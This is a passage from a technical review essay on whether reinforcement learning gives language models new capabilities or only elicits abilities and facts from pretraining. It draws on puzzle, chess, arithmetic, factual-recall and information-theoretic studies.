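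The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL made no progress because every rollout received zero reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

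Of the experiments, this one comes closest to refuting the practical ceiling. The model solved nearly all of these puzzles after RL. Before RL, it had failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average chance of solving one was below about 1 in 4,300, with 95 percent confidence.

Sun and colleagues call the abrupt rise "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. The rise may have been less sudden than it looks. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would have given the model at least one success to learn from in about half the steps. And if each step multiplied the odds of success by the same factor, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would take about as many steps as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, but would look flat on a graph with a linear scale.

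Partial credit tells the model how close a failed program came to working, but it contains no solution, and the model learned only from programs it wrote itself. The result can therefore be credited to RL in a way that a result from distillation can't. The method needs tasks with graded feedback, which test cases provide in programming. There is no obvious way to grade a near miss on a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer.

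Partial credit doesn't always work, either. On a harder Manufactoria family, the model learned to pass more of the tests but never all of them. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice recognizing patterns in a tape prepared the model for HAS, but practice reading the tape as a number didn't, even though the two were about equally difficult.

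A defender of the elicitation view could still argue that, although the syntax was new, the model already knew the method. Detecting a sequence in a string is a textbook problem in computer science, and Sun and colleagues compare the game to building finite-state automata, the standard tool for it. Their bouncing-ball results fit that reading. The trained model handled modest increases in difficulty well, but its success rate fell to single digits at the hard level. It stayed near zero on special cases where the ball repeats its path exactly, which need a different kind of solution.

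### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues address the lack of successes with a teacher model. They first measure how many attempts a model needs to solve each training problem, then select problems near the limit of what it can solve in 256 attempts. The teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model is trained on the solutions with SFT, then with ordinary RL. Cai and colleagues ran three such rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

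Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model's result on each problem separately. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that the starting models had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone would have produced a more even balance of gains and losses.

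Some of the starting scores are hard to believe, though. One of the five models was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. DeepSeek reported that it scored 86 percent on AIME 2024. In Cai and colleagues' test, it solved none of those problems on the first attempt and only 15.2 percent of MATH500, far below the 49.8 percent that the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved. Either a length limit that cut off the model's long responses or a failure to find the final answer in its output would explain these scores. In either case, training could raise the scores by teaching the model to finish in the expected form. The teacher was told to put its final answer in a box, so its solutions would have taught the model to do the same.

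Cai and colleagues also don't report results for a model given the teacher's solutions without RL. A few dozen solutions can't contain much mathematics, so RL probably contributed, but the comparison can't show how much. This is weaker evidence of what RL adds by itself than the Manufactoria result, which involved no teacher.

### Is a new combination a new capability?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They take the idea from research on how people learn, particularly the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 account of skills as combinations of older skills. Someone who holds the elicitation view can accept all their measurements and reply that the model already had the abilities being combined before RL.

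By that reply's standard, though, hardly anything would count as new. Every computer program combines a few elementary instructions, and people still consider a working program an achievement. Counting every combination as new would be too generous, since doing two familiar things in a row isn't always a discovery. A more useful test is whether anyone could have got the same performance from the starting model with reasonable effort.

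By that standard, there is a good case that the ability to combine functions is new. There are nearly 10 million ways to arrange five of the 25 functions in order, so a model can't memorize them, and a thousand attempts per problem didn't close the gap. But a better prompt might have closed it. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples in the prompt made models better at combining, though they don't report trying this on their own model. If a few solved examples had worked as well as RL, their result would count as elicitation.

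Because chess has a small set of possible moves, Shen and colleagues could check how likely each correct move had been before RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, but in the same training run it also brought out correct moves on hard puzzles that the model had almost never chosen. To a user, the second effect would look like a new ability. RL also reinforced some wrong moves, which helps explain why the total range of puzzles the larger models could solve hardly changed.

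Yuan and colleagues' strongest evidence for a general skill comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks through fine-tuning solved about 17 percent of the three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 percent, although neither run included any Countdown puzzles. So the model had learned something about combining steps that it could use outside the string task. A model that received the same RL on pairs but hadn't first learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

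## The case that pretraining sets how much RL can add

The Countdown result suggests that each camp is right about some tasks. RL might only elicit existing capabilities or might add new ones, depending on what the model can already do after pretraining. This idea is useful only if someone can predict which will happen before RL begins, because otherwise it can explain any result after the fact.

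### Problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (Xiang Yue, not the Yue who led the pass@k experiments) tested the idea in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using models whose entire training they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs of which quantities depend on which others. A template turned each graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo, and the number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, so anything longer was certainly new to it. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final number were right, which removes most of the lucky answers that make pass@k hard to interpret on competition problems.

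The team then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. On problems that pretraining had covered, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on problems longer than those pretraining had covered, by up to 42 percent. Pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which were longer than any in that run's training. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or far too hard.

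Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds real capability only if pretraining leaves room for improvement and the RL tasks are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Neither condition is very surprising. The base model already solved nearly all the shorter problems within 128 attempts, so RL could hardly raise that score, and RL can't learn from problems that the model never solves.

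The improvement at 15 to 20 operations matters more, because once practice at one level brings harder problems within reach, a developer can train the model on those next. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the model regularly to find the new edge of its ability. How long any practical ceiling lasts would largely depend on how often that edge can move.

They also varied what pretraining contained. The model saw one kind of story, context A, at every length from 2 to 20 operations. It saw another kind, context B, only in the simplest problems, with two operations, if at all. RL then drew half its problems from each context, at every length. When context B made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1 percent, RL failed to carry the longer reasoning over to context B. At 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

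So pretraining had to supply the basic steps in context B and long solutions in some other context, but not long solutions in context B itself. If the shares refer to tokens, even 1 percent is 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, or one for every parameter in the model. Midtraining, which comes after pretraining, can also supply some of what RL needs. With equal compute, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems.

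### Steps and whole solutions

Nobody knows exactly what a real model's pretraining covered, so *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two properties of the model before RL. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest practical k. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each step when the prompt sets up the step and names the operation. The weakest step determines the coverage score, since one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

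If both measures are high, Qu expects RL to amplify solutions the model already finds, with large gains in pass@1 and small ones at high k. If the model can do every step but almost never completes a solution, RL may teach it to combine the steps, as long as some attempts succeed. If it can't do the steps either, it needs more supervised training first.

To test this, Qu simplified the string-function task of Yuan and colleagues to two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small language models different supervised training, then the same 150 RL updates. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after RL.

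| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
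| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

Three models that had learned F and G separately carried out each one almost perfectly, but solved none of the test problems before RL. After RL, two of the three still solved none. A hundred examples combining F and G were enough for those two to start solving problems.

Gemma is the exception, and Qu found the reason in the training logs. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those only once, its overall success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. After RL, it solved nearly half of the test problems. That starting rate is much lower than most discussions of a practical ceiling assume, although attempts in this toy task were short and took little compute. A test can also easily miss successes this rare. A model with that success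 rate would fail all 9,600 test attempts about 64 percent of the time.

Primitive coverage was less useful. Models that had seen G only inside combined examples scored close to zero when asked to apply G alone, but after RL they used it correctly in full solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that coverage improves predictions based on support. Support alone correctly predicted whether RL would help for 17 of the 18 models in the table. RL helped those that had solved at least one test problem beforehand and did nothing for the others.

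This partly supports Yue and colleagues, since RL needed a correct solution to start from. But RL did more than make the solutions more reliable, because pass@64 also rose sharply where support was low. For example, it rose from 9 to 55 percent for Qwen2.5 after training on F and 300 combined examples.

### What it means for RL to level off

A success before RL indicates that RL can begin to work, but not how far it will go. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying that question. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters that they had first fine-tuned on worked reasoning. During RL on mathematics problems, they tracked its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. After an initial phase, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

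R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the asymptote, the rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues estimated A at 0.61, C_mid at 2,542 GPU-hours and B at 1.92 for their standard run. With those values, the model makes 90 percent of its total gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours. Another 8,000 GPU-hours raise that share to only 97 percent.

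The curve also extrapolates well to moderately larger amounts of compute. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit to the first half gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the results levelled off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that extrapolation to twice the compute is highly reliable in mathematics, though less so in programming and planning.

An asymptote applies only to one model trained on one set of problems with one RL recipe, even though it looks like the ceiling that the elicitation camp describes. Several changes to the model, problems or recipe moved it.

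| Change | Asymptote before | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's output layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Output limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02. Replacing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised the asymptote of the original recipe. Changes to loss averaging over responses, score normalization within a batch and penalties for long answers mostly affected the speed. The evidence conflicts for some choices. For example, the main comparison of two ways to overlap rollouts with updates shows similar asymptotes and a large difference in speed, but according to an appendix, this choice also shifts the asymptote.

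Khatri and colleagues then combined the best settings and reversed them one at a time. No single reversal moved the asymptote by more than the margin of error. The extra precision, which had raised the original recipe's asymptote by nine points, made little difference to the same model under the combined recipe. The asymptote of 0.52 therefore came from a defect in the original recipe that other parts of the new recipe could compensate for.

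Rounding errors held the original recipe back by almost as much as the smaller model held back the improved one, so an RL run can level off for reasons other than its base model. Scout's higher asymptote shows that the starting model matters too, and Scout needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the smaller model. But the two models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of pretraining compute to future work.

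### Varying pretraining and RL together

Shen and colleagues studied that question in chess, where they could pretrain many models and apply the same RL recipe to each. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They derived the relationship between pretraining and RL from 36 combinations at four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters).

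The models never saw ordinary language. Four tokens encode each move, and the vocabulary has 81 tokens in total. After pretraining, the models went through SFT on reasoning that consisted entirely of possible continuations of the game, followed by a chosen line of play. RL used chess puzzles with a single correct solution and gave a reward of 1 if the model found every move and 0 otherwise.

The resulting law has two parts:

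R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, and C is the RL compute. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ FLOP.

When C equals C_ref, the bracket is zero and only f(L) remains, so f(L) is the score that a model with pretraining loss L should reach after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The fitted function is f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L). It gives 24 percent for a loss of 0.50 and 43 percent for 0.45, so a small improvement in predicting human moves goes with a large improvement in solving puzzles after RL.

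The other term, g(N, T), is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If g were 0.04 (an invented value) for the model with a loss of 0.50, that model would score 16 percent at 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL, 20 percent at 10¹⁹ and 24 percent at 10²⁰. Shen and colleagues found that g rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and more weakly with model size. Models pretrained on more games scored higher and improved faster during RL.

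This is the evidence that the two stages multiply each other's returns, and the effect is modest. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law, leaving out each model size in turn, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Most of the advantage of a better-pretrained model appears in f. The law also implies that RL should receive a larger share of the total budget as that budget grows.

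The straight line in log compute approximates the middle of Khatri and colleagues' S-curve. It has no ceiling, so it fails once a model levels off. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, their strongest models soon had little left to gain, and extra pretraining no longer went with faster improvement. The condition from the word problems, that models need room to improve, thus applies to the speed of learning too.

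### How well loss predicts the result

After 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL, ranking the models from lowest to highest pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest score. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93, and at 10²⁰ FLOP it was −0.99. If RL could easily make up for weak pretraining, the correlation should have weakened as RL compute grew.

The 0.99 needs some caution, though, because some of the scores behind it are extrapolated. By the standard estimate, even 5,000 steps of RL on a 20-million-parameter model take less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smallest models' scores at 10²⁰ FLOP therefore come from extending their fitted lines more than tenfold in compute, past the point where some of these models had begun to level off.

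Tests on data outside the fit are more convincing. Shen and colleagues removed each of the 36 runs in turn, refitted the law and predicted the missing run. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they had to predict the loss as well. When they removed all 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from smaller models, the error grew to 4.8 points. This test is closest to what a developer would want from such a law, but it spans only a factor of about three in model size.

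The law predicts a model's overall score level better than it predicts how the score changes during RL. With predicted losses, it was less accurate on the typical run than a flat line at that run's average score. Shen and colleagues point out that scores barely changed in some runs, so even a tiny error looks large in comparison.

Only the 20-million-parameter models had enough RL training to estimate an asymptote. Ten of them differed only in their amount of pretraining, and their estimated asymptotes ranged from 12 to 47 percent. Models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher asymptotes, and a linear fit accounts for 90 percent of the variation. Although the models are very small, this result is the most direct evidence that pretraining changes the limit of RL when size and recipe stay the same. If the estimates are right, more RL of this kind would not let the worst-pretrained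 model catch up with the best.

### What RL did to individual moves

To trace how RL changed the choice of moves, Shen and colleagues estimated how likely a 50-million-parameter model was to play each legal move. They averaged over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle, before RL and at several points during it. They then sorted the changes into categories, three of which matter most here:

- The correct move was already among the model's three most likely moves, and RL made it more likely.
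- The correct move had a probability below 5 percent, and RL lifted it into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model had preferred.

On harder puzzles, RL more often raised the probability of unlikely correct moves, but it also more often reinforced wrong moves that the model already favoured. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95 percent probability. SFT spread the probability over many candidates and left the correct move with little. By the end of RL, the correct move ranked first, though another wrong move still had substantial probability.

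The second category doesn't necessarily show discovery, because 5 percent is a generous threshold. A move with a probability of 4 percent turns up in 16 attempts about half the time, and RL can easily learn from that. A whole solution can be much rarer than its moves. Three moves at 5 percent each come up together once in 8,000 attempts. So the result shows that RL can make unlikely solutions likely, but not that it can find moves the model would practically never have made.

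In the simplest version of the elicitation view, RL only makes a model more decisive. If so, raising all of the original probabilities to the same power and rescaling them should reproduce the model after RL. The best single power accounted for only 17 percent of the difference, which counts against this version. RL changed the model's preferences in different ways in different positions.

As RL progressed, models considered more and better candidate moves in their reasoning traces, and more often chose the best move they had considered. But they didn't look further ahead, and they still rarely worked out continuations of more than five moves. For tasks that need long plans, this is less encouraging than the rise in pass@1.

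### From chess to larger language models

To see whether the pattern holds in language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same SFT and up to 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics problems. Again, the checkpoints with lower loss reached higher scores, and loss predicted the scores more closely as RL compute grew. Checkpoints with more pretraining also improved faster.

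This check supports the direction of the effects more than the law itself. All the checkpoints come from one training run of one model, so loss falls as tokens increase, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't test the effect of model size. Since 70 percent of the data came from a mathematics collection, the run resembles very long midtraining as much as general pretraining, and longer training meant more practice in the subject later tested in RL.

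Experiments this small can establish cause and effect in a way that studies of finished commercial models can't. In the chess runs, Shen and colleagues chose how much pretraining each model received and kept the later stages the same. However, a single 200-million-parameter model generated the reasoning for SFT at every size, so the smallest models probably learned partly from a stronger one. Shen and colleagues say their numbers describe how the stages interact in a controlled setting, and warn against reading them as predictions for language models.

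Using loss as a predictor will probably be the hardest part to transfer from chess to general language models. In chess, every token in the pretraining data is a move, so a lower loss almost has to mean better knowledge of the game. A general language model's loss averages over recipes, contracts, poetry and code, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to the RL tasks. The chess models also drew on the same collection of games, whereas developers of frontier models keep changing their data.

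In Zhang and colleagues' word problems, raising context B from 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining data would probably change the average loss very little, but RL failed in context B at 0.1 percent and worked at 1 percent. Developers could reasonably use loss to forecast how much RL will add if they kept the data mix fixed. If they changed the mix, they would also need to test whether the new model ever solves the tasks planned for RL.

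## Does pretraining fix what a model knows, what it can do, or both?

A general language model's loss depends on both the facts and the skills it has learned. Knowing the year a museum opened makes the next token easier to predict, and so does knowing how to add a column of figures. Raschka describes training in terms of knowledge, with pretraining supplying it and SFT and RLVR letting the model access it. That could be right about facts but wrong about skills, in which case pretraining would limit what a model knows but not what it can do.

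A fact here means something a model can't work out from other things it knows, such as the year the museum opened. A procedure is a way of getting from a problem to a solution, such as proving a theorem by induction or tracing a bug through a program. The statement of a theorem falls in between, because a model could in principle derive it, but for most theorems it is far easier to have read it.

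What a model knows and what it can do also seem to come from pretraining data in different ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to matter across many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a method with formulae or code. So one good demonstration can help a model with a whole class of problems, whereas it has to learn facts more or less one at a time.

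Pretraining therefore teaches models procedures too, a point Raschka's summary leaves out. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) taught some procedures separately, by training models on abstract data with no factual content before the usual language, code or mathematics. This first stage improved the ordinary pretraining that followed.

### How much a model can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of storage capacity. They trained models on artificial collections of facts and found that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Later estimates go up to about 3.6 bits per parameter.

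Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether finished models behave as if they had such a limit. His benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, which models answer without tools. The hardest tiers ask, for example, for the research field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one of that person's papers or co-authors. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to scores, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation.

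Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores on his questions rose by about 1.6 points a year at a given model size, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 15 points a year if small models had been catching up with older, larger ones as fast as they have on reasoning benchmarks. Developers began using RL on a large scale during that period, so whatever it did for reasoning, it doesn't seem to have greatly increased the number of facts a model stores per parameter.

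Closed models fit the pattern loosely. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 77.2 percent, while the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 scored 76.9 and 76.5. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, and its Pro version, which uses more computation on each answer, scored only 83.4. The scores also depend on how readily a model declines to answer when unsure, because Li counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent, well below some of its predecessors, and Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals.

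### Stored facts that a model can't recall

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact or that it couldn't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues separated these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, which is close to how the fact would have appeared in pretraining. If the model supplied the missing name or date in most of eight attempts, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked ordinary questions about the fact, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model had to name the club where the band Oasis played its first show, and also name the band when given the club.

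GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, and reasoning cut that share to 11 or 12 percent. Across reasoning models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most a fifth of those it hadn't stored.

These results seem to suggest that models store more facts than Li's results do, but the two benchmarks cover different facts. One uses Wikipedia, a prominent source that developers are likely to include in pretraining, while Li's includes little-cited researchers, who are far more obscure. In Li's data, reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and made no difference in the most obscure tier, where models had presumably stored little to recover.

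In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested factual recall in models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k throughout the range they tested, up to 100 attempts, and in one case nearly doubled it. So a model may have stored a fact that it almost never produces when it answers directly.

In these experiments, reasoning improved factual recall for two reasons. The first is that extra tokens let the model compute more, even when they are meaningless. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6 percent of a set of hard factual questions correctly without reasoning, and 26.2 percent when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The second reason, which had a larger effect, is that reasoning traces tended to mention related facts. A short list of those facts, with any that gave away the answer removed, recovered most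 of the gain when the model answered without reasoning.

### Recall before and after RL

Switching reasoning on and off doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the same trained model answers both times. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used RL to train three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions without reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B further RL on trivia questions from TriviaQA and let it reason before answering.

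| Model, before → after RL | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Yang and colleagues) | 63.5 → 69.9% | 30.2 → 46.4% | 5.4 → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B (Yang and colleagues) | 54.9 → 65.9% | 22.8 → 36.9% | 3.6 → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Yang and colleagues) | 49.4 → 59.9% | 21.4 → 34.1% | 4.2 → 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Ma and Hewitt) | 60.1 → 70.0% | 30.7 → 34.9% | 3.5 → 4.1% |

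Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard for language models. RL produced large gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but almost none on SimpleQA, probably because models of this size haven't stored most of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions. A less likely explanation is that the models rarely answered a SimpleQA question correctly, so training on it gave them few rewards to learn from. When GPT-OSS-20B trained on TriviaQA instead, where rewards were plentiful, its gain on SimpleQA was still too small to be statistically significant.

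Part of such gains can come from learning the answer format a benchmark requires. GPT-OSS-20B's TriviaQA score rose by 27 points under strict matching, but by 10 under the more lenient measure in the table. Format can't explain most of the gains Yang and colleagues found, though. Their grader accepted different wordings, and SFT on correct answers, which should teach format equally well, added at most 2.6 points on Natural Questions, where RL added 13 to 16.

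The gains came mostly from facts the original models could already recall in some attempts. With one or two attempts, the RL-trained models often did as well as the originals with 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts the originals had nearly caught up. RL fixed about half of the questions that the original model had got wrong but answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 random attempts. When the right answer never appeared in 128 attempts, RL fixed 6 to 13 percent. The original model may still have contained those facts, since 128 attempts can easily miss a rare answer.

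Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a stricter test. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions about facts it had probably never seen, judging by searches of large text collections. They then tested it on facts that were common in those collections but that the model had failed to produce in three attempts. The training and test questions covered different types of relation, so a model tested on birthplaces, for example, had not practiced them in training. RL raised accuracy from zero to 10.1 percent, while SFT on the same data raised it only to 1 percent. Choosing questions a model has just failed guarantees some improvement by luck, but that would have helped the SFT model too.

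They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, R1 scored 77.8 percent and V3 scored 54.1 percent. A prompt telling V3 to work down the hierarchy of codes before answering raised its score to 71.7 percent. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, a similar prompt closed the gap completely. V3 and R1 differ in more than RL, but if a prompt can recover most of the difference in factual knowledge, V3 already had that knowledge.

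### How much information a reward carries

A sentence in the pretraining data states a fact outright. RLVR only tells the model whether its own attempt was right, and an expected result tells it little. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 0.5, that is 1 bit, the most a pass-or-fail reward can carry. At p = 0.01, it is about 0.08 bits, and at p = 0.001 about 0.01. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the total for a task with k rollouts as k × H. The text of the rollouts adds nothing from outside, because the model wrote it.

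Suppose a model knows only that a museum opened in one of 500 equally likely years. A training document that states the year supplies all of the roughly 9 bits needed to identify it at once, although the model may have to read the document several times to memorize it. In RL, each guess has a 1 in 500 chance of being right and carries about 0.02 bits, so the model needs about 500 guesses on average to hit the right year once. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports that 60 small training runs confirmed this kind of scaling.

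The limit also applies to whole training runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, so the model could learn at most 5.3 million bits from them. That would be enough for about 590,000 founding years if every attempt had an even chance of success and the model learned nothing else. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 2,600 times as much, so even a run a thousand times longer couldn't supply half of what such a model can hold.

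Pretraining provides much more information per token than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and calculates that it has about 3 bits of weights per training token. This counts the full size of the weights, about 30 bits per parameter. If each parameter stores 2 bits of facts, the figure falls to 0.2 bits per token. A 10,000-token rollout with a single reward still provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 2,000 times less.

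The gains in recall are consistent with this. The bound limits what RL can bring in from outside, but not how much RL can change the odds of producing something already in the weights. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, no training question concerned the facts in the test, so the rewards carried no information about them. The model must have had those facts already, apart from any it guessed.

The evidence therefore supports a practical ceiling on the facts a model can recall after RL. RL can bring a model closer to recalling every fact it has stored, but it can add very few new ones. Pretraining doesn't set this ceiling alone, because midtraining and SFT data also contain explicit facts.

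### How few bits a skill may need

Skills differ from facts because one procedure applies to many problems. In 10,000 bits, or about 200 words of plain text, you could store the founding years of about 1,100 museums or a short program that solves every problem of a certain kind. At 0.08 bits per rollout, the rewards from about 125,000 rollouts would carry that much information, and that is 2 percent of the rollouts in R1-Zero's run. No real training procedure uses the information so efficiently, but the comparison shows why reinforcement learning might be adequate for learning skills even though it is a poor way to learn facts.

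The best evidence comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, sets how much information the addition can hold. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B with RL on mathematics problems and found that even rank 1, with about 3 million trained parameters, performed as well as training all 8 billion. The lab had expected this because about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each gave the model at most 320,000 bits to absorb. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank additions ran out of capacity and fell behind full training. *Tina* also found that RL with LoRA could match full RL, on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

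Morris and colleagues went much further, using RL to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83 percent. Some of the RL gain probably reflects the test set-up, because elsewhere the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2 percent, a figure taken from earlier work. The average over GSM8K and five harder benchmarks is more informative. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 numbers, and to 55.2 percent when RL could change every parameter.

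This shows that RL provides enough information to improve reasoning a great deal. It is also one of the better arguments for the elicitation view. Instructions for solving competition problems could not fit in 26 bytes, so the 13 numbers must work by adjusting abilities the model already has. The method also supports this view, since it builds the addition from the dominant directions of the existing weight matrices and learns only how to recombine them. Larger models needed smaller additions, and Llama needed a larger one than Qwen, whose pretraining may have included similar problems.

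But the smallest additions didn't recover all the gains from full RL, so some of what RL teaches evidently requires training more parameters. On AIME24, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics rose from 13.3 to 40 percent with full RL, but never got past 30 percent with up to 100,000 trained parameters. The exact difference is uncertain on so few problems, but full RL also stayed well ahead on the average of all six benchmarks.

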